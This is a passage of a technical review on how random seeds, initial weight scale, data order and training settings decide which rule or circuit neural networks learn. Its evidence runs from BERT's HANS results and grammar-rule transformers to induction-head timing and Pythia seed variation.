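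There are 16 ordered pairs of operations, and the training data followed the rule for 14 of them. For "3 then 4", the researchers deliberately set the wrong target, subtracting 6 instead of 10. They left "4 then 3" out of training and used it as an out-of-distribution test. On that test, a network that has learned the separate operations should subtract 10, while one that ignores the order of the symbols should subtract 6, as it learned to do for "3 then 4".

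Networks with small starting weights learned the rule, while those with larger ones learned the copied answer. With still larger weights, deep networks failed even on pairs from the training data. In two-layer networks that copied the answer, the first layer merged the two operation symbols before the number came in, so "3 then 4" and "4 then 3" looked alike. In two-layer networks that followed the rule, the first layer combined the number with each operation separately, and the second layer merged the results. Small starting weights also gave embeddings in which the numbers lay in order of value, which large ones did not.

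Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small initial weights has to enlarge them to gain capacity, so it learns the mechanism that needs the least capacity. Learning four operations needs less than memorizing a result for each of the ten unordered pairs.

Their maps of scale and depth give little information about individual seeds. For each of three seeds, they trained networks at nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each candidate answer, then averaged over the seeds. This shows which solutions a scale can produce but not how often it produces them. Different seeds may well lead to different solutions near the boundary between the two, and a predictor based on the initial weights would be most useful there.

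GPT-2, a larger transformer, showed a similar trend with the scale of the initial weights. Small initial weights also did better on three established tests of composition and reasoning, but those runs used stronger weight decay, which on its own favours learning the rule.

### When training erases the effect of scale

The effect of scale depends on the rest of the training setup. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained 6,250 ResNet-9 networks, which are small image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. They used 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard value, with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds for each combination. Every network trained for 300 passes through the data at a low learning rate that started at 0.001 and decayed. They took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run and averaged test accuracy over seeds.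 They defined "initialization memory" as the gap in average accuracy between the best and worst scales.

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points before rounding. Yet average training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the gaps were 4.3, 4.7 and 4.0 points. The overall size of the trained weights also depended on their starting size under SGD, while the other three optimizers brought different starting sizes towards a common value.

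A model with two weights shows how training can preserve or erase such a dependence. Let the model's output be abx, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. A gradient step with learning rate η changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. The imbalance D = a² − b² then becomes

D_new = (1 − η²g²)D

With infinitely small steps, D stays at the starting imbalance, D₀. If the product ends at p, the final size of the weights is a² + b² = √(D₀² + 4p²). For p = 1, this size is 2 if D₀ = 0 and about 3.6 if D₀ = 3, so the trained weights still depend on the starting imbalance.

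Three processes can erase the imbalance:

- **Finite steps:** each step shrinks D by an amount that depends on η². The part that comes from random differences between batches is proportional to 1/b, where b is now the batch size. Over K steps, the effect accumulates as Kη²/b.
- **Weight decay:** decay of strength λ shrinks D exponentially, at a pace set by Kηλ.
- **Adaptive optimizers:** with Adam's separate step size for each weight, the changes in a² and b² no longer cancel. The effect accumulates as Kη, which is much faster when η is small.

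Das and colleagues use these three quantities to estimate how long forgetting takes, though they proved the results only for linear networks. The first estimate can be checked against their SGD runs without weight decay. The values below ignore learning-rate decay, and several rows are based on a single seed.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Kη²/b | Accuracy gap (points) |
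|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

Sorting the gaps by clock value puts them in order of size, except for one small reversal. The clock also explains why 5,000 passes at a low learning rate made so little difference. The gap shrank substantially only once the clock passed 1.

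Weight decay reduced the gap faster. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a decay strength of 0.001 gave a weight-decay clock value of 0.94 and left a gap of 17.4 points. A strength of 0.005 gave a value of 4.7 and left a gap of 0.9 points. At 4.7 on the SGD clock, the gap was 9.7 points, so values on different clocks aren't interchangeable.

The effect on accuracy disappeared under a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images. With batches of 128, networks reached 94.2% accuracy at both the smallest and the largest initial scale. Das and colleagues tested only those two scales with this recipe. They also measured only accuracy, not mechanism, so the networks may still keep traces of their particular starting weights.

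### Differences between recipes and differences between seeds

Scale explains why one recipe leads to 85% accuracy and another to 59%, but not why two seeds of the same recipe differ. In the low-learning-rate SGD runs with batches of 128, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds at the same scale was only 0.3 to 0.7 points. The initial weights differ slightly in overall size between seeds, but with more than six million weights the difference should be well under 1%. Near the standard scale, even a 1% difference would change accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

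Results can also vary widely between seeds at a single scale. When Das and colleagues used the well-tuned SGD recipe with batches of 16, accuracy at the smallest scale averaged 86.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some runs nearly diverged during the first pass through the data and never fully recovered. The same seed set both the initial weights and the data order, so either could have caused the variation.

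The overall scale of the initial weights barely varies between seeds, but the relative sizes of the weights in different parts of the network can vary. Woodworth and colleagues found that these relative sizes affect the solution in the lazy limit but not in the rich one. In the example with 2a + b = 2, suppose chance makes b's weights start twice as large as a's. If a's weights start at 1, the solution moves from (0.80, 0.39) with equal starting weights to (0.50, 1.00). If they start at 0.01, it moves only from (0.995, 0.01) to (0.98, 0.04). Chance differences in the starting weights therefore affect the result more when the scale is large.

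A small scale has that advantage only when the task has one best solution. If both inputs were 1, the constraint would be a + b = 2, and every nonnegative solution would have the same sum of absolute values. Because b has larger starting weights, it would then end up four times as large as a at any scale, giving the solution (0.4, 1.6). Modular addition is similar, since no frequency suits the task better than another.

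## Which rule a language classifier or grammar model adopts

A shortcut often fits language data as well as the rules of grammar do, so networks that follow different rules can give the same answers on ordinary test data. An out-of-distribution test can distinguish these networks by using sentences for which the rules give different answers.

One suitable task is natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Suppose the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor". A network that relies on word overlap will answer yes, because the sentences contain the same words. A network that uses syntax will distinguish the visitor from the person visited and answer no. On an easier pair, such as "The old dog slept" and "The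 dog slept", both methods give the correct answer.

### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used this kind of test on BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time continuing its training from the same pretrained weights on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The runs differed only in their data order and in the initial weights of the classifier, a small new layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

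On ordinary MNLI examples, the accuracy of the 100 runs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. All the runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make shortcuts fail. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, compared with 50% for random guessing. The table breaks these pairs down by sentence type, with invented examples.

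| Type | Example of a pair without entailment | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse called the cook → The cook called the nurse | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Added phrase | The nurse near the pilot called the cook → The cook called the pilot | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The nurse called the cook who the pilot knew → The cook called the pilot | 9% | 33% | 67% |
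| Conjunction | The nurse called the cook and the pilot → The cook called the pilot | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The nurse was called by the cook → The nurse called the cook | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Every run scored between 93% and 98% on pairs with high overlap where the first sentence does entail the second, so the better runs were not just answering "not entailed" to everything. But no run used syntax consistently, since even the best got only 4% of the passive sentences right. The runs seem to differ in how much they rely on word overlap, rather than dividing neatly into those that follow the shortcut and those that follow the grammar.

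The wide range may also exaggerate the differences inside the networks. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) points out that such test sets contain many very similar examples. A small change in how a network handles one sentence pattern can therefore change its answers to many examples at once.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, so small differences at the start decide which one a run reaches. They didn't test this. Each run changed both the classifier's initial weights and the data order, so their results don't show which of the two matters.

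### Separating initial weights from data order

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) varied the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training data separately. They fine-tuned a larger version of BERT with every combination of 25 initializations and 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and with 15 of each on a larger one, for a total of 2,100 runs. The new classifier layer contained only 2,048 of the network's 340 million weights.

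For each dataset, they measured how much the scores varied across all runs, then the average variation among runs with the same initialization or the same data order. The table gives these standard deviations, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | All runs | Same initialization | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE (entailment) | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
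| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST (positive or negative film reviews) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that initialization and data order contribute comparably to the variation, but either alone explains little of it. On MRPC, holding the initialization fixed removes only about 10% of the variance, and holding the data order fixed removes about 6%. Most of the rest must come from the particular combination or from other randomness in training, and these can't be separated with only one run per combination. In pretraining, Yang and Park also found that the combination mattered and that neither part alone predicted the result. By Dodge and colleagues' figures, any feature of the classifier's initial weights could account for at most roughly a fifth of the variance on CoLA, a tenth or less on MRPC and RTE, and almost none on SST.

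Some initializations nevertheless did well on several tasks. Initialization 12 ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If the rankings on the four datasets were unrelated, the chance that any of the 15 initializations used on all four would have a product of ranks this low is about 1 in 400, so the pattern is probably not a coincidence. Dodge and colleagues left open what makes an initialization good. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found no seed that was best across a wider range of language tasks, but it compared only five seeds, so it could easily have missed a rare good one.

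Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seeds on individual datasets and found a significant difference in all eight comparisons, four between initializations and four between data orders. These results are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the researchers picked the two extremes after seeing the results, and the extremes of 25 groups will differ noticeably even by chance. After a strict correction for the number of possible pairs, only two differences remain significant, between initializations on MRPC and between data orders on SST.

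A good initialization may also do no more than prevent training from failing. On the three small datasets, some runs diverged and scored about the same as always giving the most common answer. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows that this instability depends on the network's size. It fine-tuned both versions of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC and estimated how much the runs would differ on unlimited test data. The standard deviation was 2.08 percentage points for the larger version and 0.21 for the smaller one, which McCoy and colleagues used.

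### Stopping weak runs early

Dodge and colleagues also asked whether early scores could identify runs not worth finishing. On the three small datasets, the ranking of runs partway through the first of three training passes correlated strongly with their final ranking. On CoLA, the diverging runs were recognizable halfway through the first pass. On SST, the correlation was strong only after two passes, when most of the training was over.

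These correlations probably make early scores look more reliable than they are. They compare each run's best score so far, so if a run peaks early, the same score counts as both its early and its later score. Failed runs are also easy to distinguish from successful ones, which raises the correlation even if early scores barely predict how the successful runs will rank.

With enough computation for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best strategy was to start 41 runs and continue only the most promising 11 after 30% of training. Across the four datasets, strategies like this gave small but fairly consistent improvements over training fewer runs to the end. The researchers chose the best strategy using the same runs on which they measured the improvement, so the gains on new runs might be smaller.

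Early scores on ordinary data are unlikely to predict which rule a run will adopt. McCoy and colleagues' runs scored almost the same on ordinary data even at the end of training, when their HANS scores differed widely.

### Runs joined by low-loss lines

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the differences in the weights of McCoy and colleagues' 100 trained networks. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the way. They first compared the five runs with the highest accuracy on the word-overlap category of HANS and the five with the lowest. The loss stayed low between two runs from the same end of the ranking, but there was a barrier of higher loss between runs from opposite ends.

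They then sorted all 100 runs into two groups using only the barriers between them. The larger group averaged 30.1% on the word-overlap category, and the smaller group of 12 runs averaged 9.6%. On MNLI itself, their averages were 84.4% and 83.9%. Reordering neurons can sometimes remove a barrier between two networks, but a search for a better alignment found none, so the separation is probably real.

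*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the match when it describes grouping the runs by barriers as essentially equivalent to grouping them by HANS score. Scores within the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points, close to the 12 points across all 100 runs. Group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS scores, calculated from the two groups' averages and spreads.

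Runs in the larger group also relied on a shortcut. They tended to predict that a sentence entails every complete clause within it, for example, that "If the nurse slept, the cook left" entails "The nurse slept". This mistake requires some sensitivity to sentence structure, which the smaller group seemed to lack.

Juneja and colleagues also found two groups on QQP, where the network has to recognize duplicate questions, but the link to a rule is less clear there. The groups' average scores were 0.436 and 0.424 on a test with rearranged word order, and 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary data. Relative to the variation within the larger group, the gap between the groups was bigger on the ordinary data.

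Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP runs at three stages of fine-tuning to see whether a run's final group can be predicted early. Runs near the centre of either group moved closer to it. Some runs near the edge of the group that did worse on the rearranged questions drifted towards the other group. A run's position partway through training therefore gives some indication of where it will finish, at least if it is far from the boundary. Juneja and colleagues suggest using this for early prediction, but they didn't test how often it would be right. The method also needs other runs for comparison, and measuring the barriers among 100 runs at one stage took 114 GPU hours.

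One experiment comes close to editing the initial weights. Juneja and colleagues first trained only the classifier layer, with BERT's weights frozen, and then trained the whole network. The first stage has essentially one best solution, so every run should start the second with a similar classifier, whatever its seed. The barriers between runs became much smaller and the clear division into groups disappeared, although one run remained slightly separate from the others. This suggests that the classifier's random starting weights help create the groups. However, starting with a trained classifier also changes how much fine-tuning alters the rest of the network, which could also explain the result.

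A run may end up apart from the others even if they all start with the same classifier weights. Among 48 runs on CoLA that apparently differed only in data order, one was separated from the rest by barriers and did better on sentences from unfamiliar sources. More pretraining may reduce the seed's influence. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, did better than BERT on HANS, and its runs formed no clear groups.

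### Two grammar rules in the same data

BERT's pretrained weights may already favour some rules over others. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, removed that influence by training small transformers from scratch. The main task was to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule of English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

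In the training questions, the main auxiliary always came first, so both rules gave the same answer. The out-of-distribution test used sentences like the unicorn example, on which a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. Every network got all the ordinary test questions right.

The networks also trained on a second task, copying statements. This let the researchers include centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt the main clause as "who doesn't sing" does above, without showing the networks how to turn such sentences into questions. When no copied statements contained these clauses, none of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule, so the true success rate is probably below 6%. When all of them did, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

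Mixed data gave less predictable results. Qin and colleagues combined centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones, in which the extra clause comes at the end, as in "The dog chased the cat that slept". They trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures and tested each network every 2,000 steps. Many runs never settled, and their out-of-distribution accuracy kept swinging although their in-distribution accuracy was stable. The runs that settled ended near 0% or 100% out-of-distribution accuracy on every mixture. When one kind of statement dominated, most of these runs followed the rule it favoured, but with 10% right-branching statements, some settled on one rule and some on the other.

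If a run's score keeps swinging, its final value depends partly on when training stopped. A useful prediction for mixed data would therefore need to cover both whether a run will settle and which rule it will follow.

The variety of sentence structures also affected whether training was stable. When the centre-embedded statements used fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen and similar ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

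On the original version of this task, early test scores did not predict how the seeds would later differ. When the training loss levelled off, every run scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test, so all of them were following the linear rule. Their scores diverged only later. A predictor measured when the loss levelled off would have to use something other than the networks' answers to the test questions, such as their weights or internal activity.

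### Reading the rule from attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked for such a sign in the networks' attention patterns. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. In the training data, a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was always properly nested, so counting was enough. The string ")(" distinguishes counting from checking the nesting, because it has equal numbers of each bracket but closes one before opening any.

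Again, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and seed, but one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that, on ordinary strings, distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Adding these attention patterns to the training settings improved predictions of which rule a network would follow, so the patterns helped to distinguish networks trained with the same settings.

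However, these heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Some had the opposite effect, and the network followed the nesting rule more closely when the researchers disabled them. In a separate group of 79 question-formation networks, an attention pattern also predicted the hierarchical rule, but disabling the relevant heads did not change the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. The patterns help identify which rule a finished network follows, but Li and colleagues did not use them to forecast that rule from the start of training.

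Early behaviour can even be misleading on this task. Several one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket for a time before they ended up counting. Other one-layer networks, trained without weight decay, still judged such strings by the first bracket at the end of training.

### How much the data leave to the seed

The training data largely determine which rule a model learns when they strongly favour one. For example, no run learned the hierarchical rule when the data lacked centre-embedded sentences. When the evidence is mixed, the data influence how many runs adopt each rule but don't determine which rule a particular run adopts.

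Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in a larger pretrained network. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then continued training it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. With 5% multiple-choice questions, most runs failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into a group that still failed and a group that had learned the format. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. A version of the model three times as large learned the format in every run with the 10% mixture.

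Zhao and colleagues also trained hundreds of small transformers on addition and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, even where the most common result jumped from failure to success. An architecture can therefore be large enough to learn a solution and still fail to learn it with many random seeds.

The seed's remaining effect could come from the initialization, the data order or their combination. Dodge and colleagues' grid suggests that the combination matters most in fine-tuning, but they measured ordinary accuracy on tasks where some runs failed outright. McCoy and colleagues varied the initialization and data order together, as did Qin and colleagues in the runs that first agreed across seeds and later diverged, so their results can't show how much of the choice between rules could be predicted from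 the initial weights.

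## When attention patterns form and whether they last

Howe's most successful forecasts used an attention pattern that formed shortly before transformers became able to continue a repeated sequence. Researchers know in detail how this ability works and have tracked its development during training in many networks.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers for each one. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token i it computes three further lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value. The weight that the head puts on token j when it processes token i is, apart from a scaling factor,

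weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

where qᵢ · kⱼ is larger the better the query matches the key, and the sum covers every token up to i. The head averages the values with these weights and adds the result to the numbers stored for token i. Its attention pattern is the full table of weights. If all the keys match about equally well, the pattern is almost uniform. If one key matches much better than the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that token.

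Suppose a text mentions "Mira Solberg" and later "Mira" again, with each name a single token. Two attention heads can together predict that "Solberg" comes next. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so it adds to "Solberg" the information that "Mira" preceded it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mira" uses that information to find "Solberg" and copy it to the output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides this circuit into five steps, two in the previous-token head and three in the induction head. The induction head can't find "Solberg" this way until the previous-token head works, which helps explain why the ability appears suddenly.

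*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied these heads in language models of many sizes. The heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the same period, the models improved sharply at in-context learning, which means using information in the input to do a task without changing the weights.

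### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for quantities that determine when these heads form. They gave each network a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that an induction head should copy. They defined the time of formation as the point where the highest score among the heads began its steep rise. It depended on the batch size B, the number of sequences per gradient step, and the context size C, the number of tokens per sequence:

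steps until formation ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Larger batches and longer contexts therefore reduce the number of steps before the attention pattern forms but increase the number of tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, although this seems to include the runs that Aoyama and colleagues used to fit the formula.

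Both predictors are training settings, so the formula makes the same prediction for every seed trained with the same settings. Ignoring the seed loses little accuracy here, because when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations of settings with three seeds each, the heads formed at similar times within each combination. Three seeds are too few to measure the variation between seeds well, but it was small compared with the effect of the settings.

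The training data affect whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated text with realistic word pairs and varied two properties of it. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared comes up again, and reliability is how often the same token follows it as before. The induction score crossed the halfway mark at about

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 10%, the boundary is at a reliability of about 37%, and at a frequency of 1% it rises to about 89%. The heads formed in networks well above this boundary but not in those well below it. The seed might determine the outcome near the boundary, as it does when training data give mixed evidence for two grammar rules. Aoyama and colleagues report one network for each of their 60 combinations, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

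### Two clusters of seeds

Other abilities vary much more between seeds. In their addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested networks on 40-digit sums, five digits longer than any in training. Larger networks succeeded with more seeds, while every network at the smallest sizes failed. For networks with at least two attention heads per layer or at least three layers, the scores of the 200 seeds at each size formed two clusters, one near failure and one much higher. Single-layer networks never succeeded, however wide, although they added perfectly at the lengths they were trained on.

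Training only one network at each size can give a misleading picture of how an ability develops with size. When Zhao and colleagues used the same seed numbers across network sizes on a counting task, accuracy rose abruptly with size for seed 93 and smoothly for seed 205. The initial weights a seed number produces at one size aren't meaningfully related to those it produces at another, so this result doesn't show that 205 is a better seed.

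Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any single token of the answer. Accuracy could have created the clusters artificially, because it counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure, whereas this loss changes smoothly as the network improves. In their partly reinitialized language model, the loss on multiple-choice questions also formed two clusters, while the loss on ordinary training text in the same runs had a single peak.

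Adding layers can make networks apply a rule more consistently without leading every seed to the same rule. In the question-formation task, when 90% of the copied sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, most three-layer networks scored around 70% on the test that separates the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

### Repetition in fifty language models

Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten per size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps.

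Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these 50 runs to find when a model learns to repeat a string. The prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token. A model passed if it ranked the missing token first at the end of training. If it passed, they searched its checkpoints to find when it had first done so. At the smaller sizes, models trained from different seeds learned the task at widely different steps, and some had not learned it by the end of training. At 160 million and 410 million weights, the models learned it with all ten seeds. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

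These times depend partly on the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model could learn to complete different strings at different steps. When they tested the 410-million-weight models on several strings, only seven of the ten seeds counted as able to copy all of them. A model that "never" learned the main prompt may therefore have been able to copy other strings.

The wide spread and the regular timing that Aoyama and colleagues found may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the first signs of induction heads at about step 390 for Pythia's batch and context sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues also note that basic circuits appear early in Pythia models, regardless of size. Even small models succeeded early on Baherwani and colleagues' simpler test, in which the model must complete a word that appeared earlier in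 the prompt. Models learned to copy a whole string later and at less predictable times, so this presumably requires more than the first induction heads.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to the initialization. The Pythia runs can't establish that, because each new seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

### Inserting later attention into an earlier checkpoint

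For each model that learned the repetition task, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it. In between, the probability of the correct token rose sharply. They tested whether attention was responsible as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replace one head's pattern with the recorded one.
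3. Measure how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat for every head.
4. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects, all at once.

The analysis excluded heads whose attention was shifting towards the first token from every position, a common pattern with no clear connection to the task. Some heads with large effects had changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to the previous token, and others to attending to the token they should copy. Replacing all 16 attention patterns recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer recovered less.

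The experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right attention patterns but could not yet produce them. This is stronger evidence than disabling a head in the finished model, which shows only that the finished model depends on that head. But the inserted patterns already point to the token that the model has to copy, so they supply the result of a search that the earlier checkpoint couldn't carry out. The researchers also selected the heads by their effect on that same prompt, and the heads that mattered often differed between strings. On average, two strings shared only about six of their top 16 heads, compared with one or two by chance.

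None of this explains why the ability appears earlier with one seed than with another. In both fast and slow runs, it would appear when the patterns form. Explaining the difference in timing would require finding something that differs between the runs before then, such as a head whose initial queries and keys already favour matching tokens. Baherwani and colleagues didn't look for such a feature.

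The researchers did intervene in how attention patterns form on artificial tasks, including a version of sparse parity. The input is a list of 16 bits, and each of the 16 outputs is the parity of a different subset. A one-layer transformer learned the outputs one at a time, with sudden drops in loss, and different seeds learned them in different orders. With eight relevant bits per output, the transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a constant to the attention scores of the relevant bits throughout training, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. On this task, then, learning is slow because the transformer takes a long time to find the right attention pattern.

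The search became harder with longer inputs. With 8 bits, the network could learn subsets of any size, but with 32 it usually succeeded only if each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. Adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so more heads give more chances of finding it, much as extra width gives a parity network more chances of a favourable neuron. That would also explain why larger language models succeed from more random seeds, though nobody has tested this by comparing the starting weights of their heads.

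Baherwani and colleagues changed the starting weights for language training by first training models with 160 million weights on strings of brackets or the output of simple cellular automata. Across four seeds, these models tended to complete repeated words earlier than models that started from random weights, even counting the extra training. They showed no consistent gain in continuing numbered lists. Starting weights can therefore affect when a model learns to complete repeated words, but the artificial training changed them in too many ways to show which feature mattered.

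### Two unstable runs

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for seeds whose final scores on four sets of questions were unusually high or low for their model size. Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, were more than two standard deviations from the average. Both did worse than the others and had spikes in their training loss. Their problem appears to be unstable training rather than a choice between two working mechanisms. Seed 4, the weaker of the two, was even among the seven that could copy every string in Baherwani and colleagues' test.

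To see when these runs went wrong, the researchers summarized every checkpoint with 14 statistics of its weights, such as overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts the checkpoints into a few states and estimates how a run moves between them. Stable runs passed through five states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 entered the third state early, never made the normal move to the fourth, and later returned to states they had already left. Both runs began to deviate long before their scores fell.

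An early deviation is useful for forecasting only if researchers can recognize it at the time. Van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state, and these counts explained 99% of the variation in final scores at this size. But they used complete runs and fitted several parameters to only ten results, two of which were extreme. With partial runs, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) to predict final scores reliably. At the other four sizes, where no run failed, even counts from complete runs explained only 3% to 75% of the variation.

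When the researchers sorted the 410-million-weight checkpoints using states learned from models with 31, 70 or 160 million weights, the counts still explained at least 96% of the variation, so the states were not just a product of fitting the model to the two failures. With states from the 14-million-weight models, the counts explained only 18%. The results suggest that the warning signs resemble patterns in smaller models, but two failures are too few to estimate how often an alarm based on those signs would be wrong.

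Van der Wal and colleagues also released six runs at 160 million weights that could help separate the causes of variation. Three change only the data seed, and three change only the seed for the initial weights. *PolyPythias* reports no separate results for these runs, so it doesn't show which source of randomness matters more. All ten regular seeds at this size learned to repeat the string, so the six runs would be more useful for studying when the ability appears than whether it does.

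### When in-context learning fades

An attention circuit can also form early and later lose its role. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label a picture of a handwritten character after seeing eight labelled pictures. Three of the eight showed the same character as the picture to be labelled, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from the context or learn it in its weights.

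To distinguish the two strategies, Singh and colleagues tested the networks on sequences that randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters, so the correct answer was available only from the context. Accuracy on this test rose early in training, then gradually fell, while the training loss kept improving. Earlier work with the same settings stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, and so missed the decline. The decline occurred at every network depth they tried and did not differ qualitatively between the two seeds they used. This suggests that the training recipe caused it, although testing only two seeds could easily miss an exception.

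Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer and examined what replaced it. Suppose that character P always has label 7 in training and Q always has label 9. A test sequence swaps the two labels, then presents P without one. Early in training the network mostly predicted 9, the label it could copy from the context, but by the end it predicted 7, the label it had learned in training.

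The network's final strategy was a hybrid. It used learned associations to choose among the labels in the context, regardless of which pictures they were paired with. It had not simply memorized the labels, since it did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context.

Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which copied a label to the output. The change happened in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints of one run. Inserting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints barely changed their behaviour at any point after the initial plateau. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second from later ones, behaviour stopped changing.

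The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Early in that period, a researcher examining the network would have found a working induction circuit. The researcher would have been wrong to predict that the finished network would use it, even though the second-layer heads were still there at the end.

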